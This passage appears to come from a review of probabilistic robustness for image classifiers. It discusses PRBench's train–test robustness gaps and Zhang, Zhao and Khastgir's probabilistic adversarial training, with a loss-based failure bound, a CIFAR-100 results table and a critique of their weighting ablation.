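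PRBench also measures how much robustness is lost on new images. At a noise level of 0.03, the gap between training and test images was 4.8 percentage points for models trained on random noise, 11.4 for PGD and 11.7 for AT-PR. These can't be differences in R as the table reports it, since adding 11.4 points to 99.6% gives more than 100%. They make sense if misclassified images count as failures, in which case much of the gap is lower accuracy on new images. AT-PR is slow, taking 160 seconds for each pass through the training data, compared with 30 for PGD and three for standard training or random noise.

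### Training for probabilistic robustness

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, try to improve probabilistic robustness directly by deriving a lower bound on it that training can raise. The bound is written in terms of the distance between two probability distributions, but some terms cancel, leaving a limit on the failure rate that depends only on the average loss. A network that mislabels an image gives the correct label a probability of at most one half, so the usual training loss on that image is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. The share of perturbed images that fail is therefore at most the average loss divided by 0.69. If the average loss under random noise is 0.05, at most about 7% of perturbations can cause a mistake.

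Raising this bound means lowering the average loss on randomly perturbed images, which training with random noise already does. In practice, the new method differs by searching near each original for images to train on, favouring those with a high loss, and then giving the most extreme ones slightly less weight.

It had the highest probabilistic robustness in all 16 comparisons, which covered two datasets, two network designs and four noise levels. Most of its leads were small. The table shows one of the larger ones, for the bigger network on CIFAR-100 at the strongest noise level, 0.2. The last column is again A × R.

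| Training method | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy under PGD attack | Probabilistic robustness | A × R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.4% | 0% | 6.2% | 4.4% |
| PGD | 49.6% | 24.0% | 59.0% | 29.2% |
| Probabilistic adversarial training | 50.0% | 17.3% | 67.1% | 33.5% |

The gain over PGD came with lower worst-case robustness, as Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir expected, because the weights make extreme cases count for less. They attribute part of the gain to the weights, since removing them lowered probabilistic robustness from 67.1% to 64.0%. But their example setting multiplies each image's weight by e^(−0.001 × loss), so two images whose losses differ by 10 differ in weight by only 1%. It would be surprising if such a small adjustment explained the three-point drop. Repeating the training with different random seeds would show how much of the drop is due to chance.

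Which network is more reliable depends on how often such noise occurs in use. On clean images, the standard network is about 20 points more accurate than the one trained with probabilistic adversarial training, but on noisy images it is about 29 points less accurate. By these figures, probabilistic adversarial training would reduce the pmi only if more than about 41% of inputs in use were this noisy.
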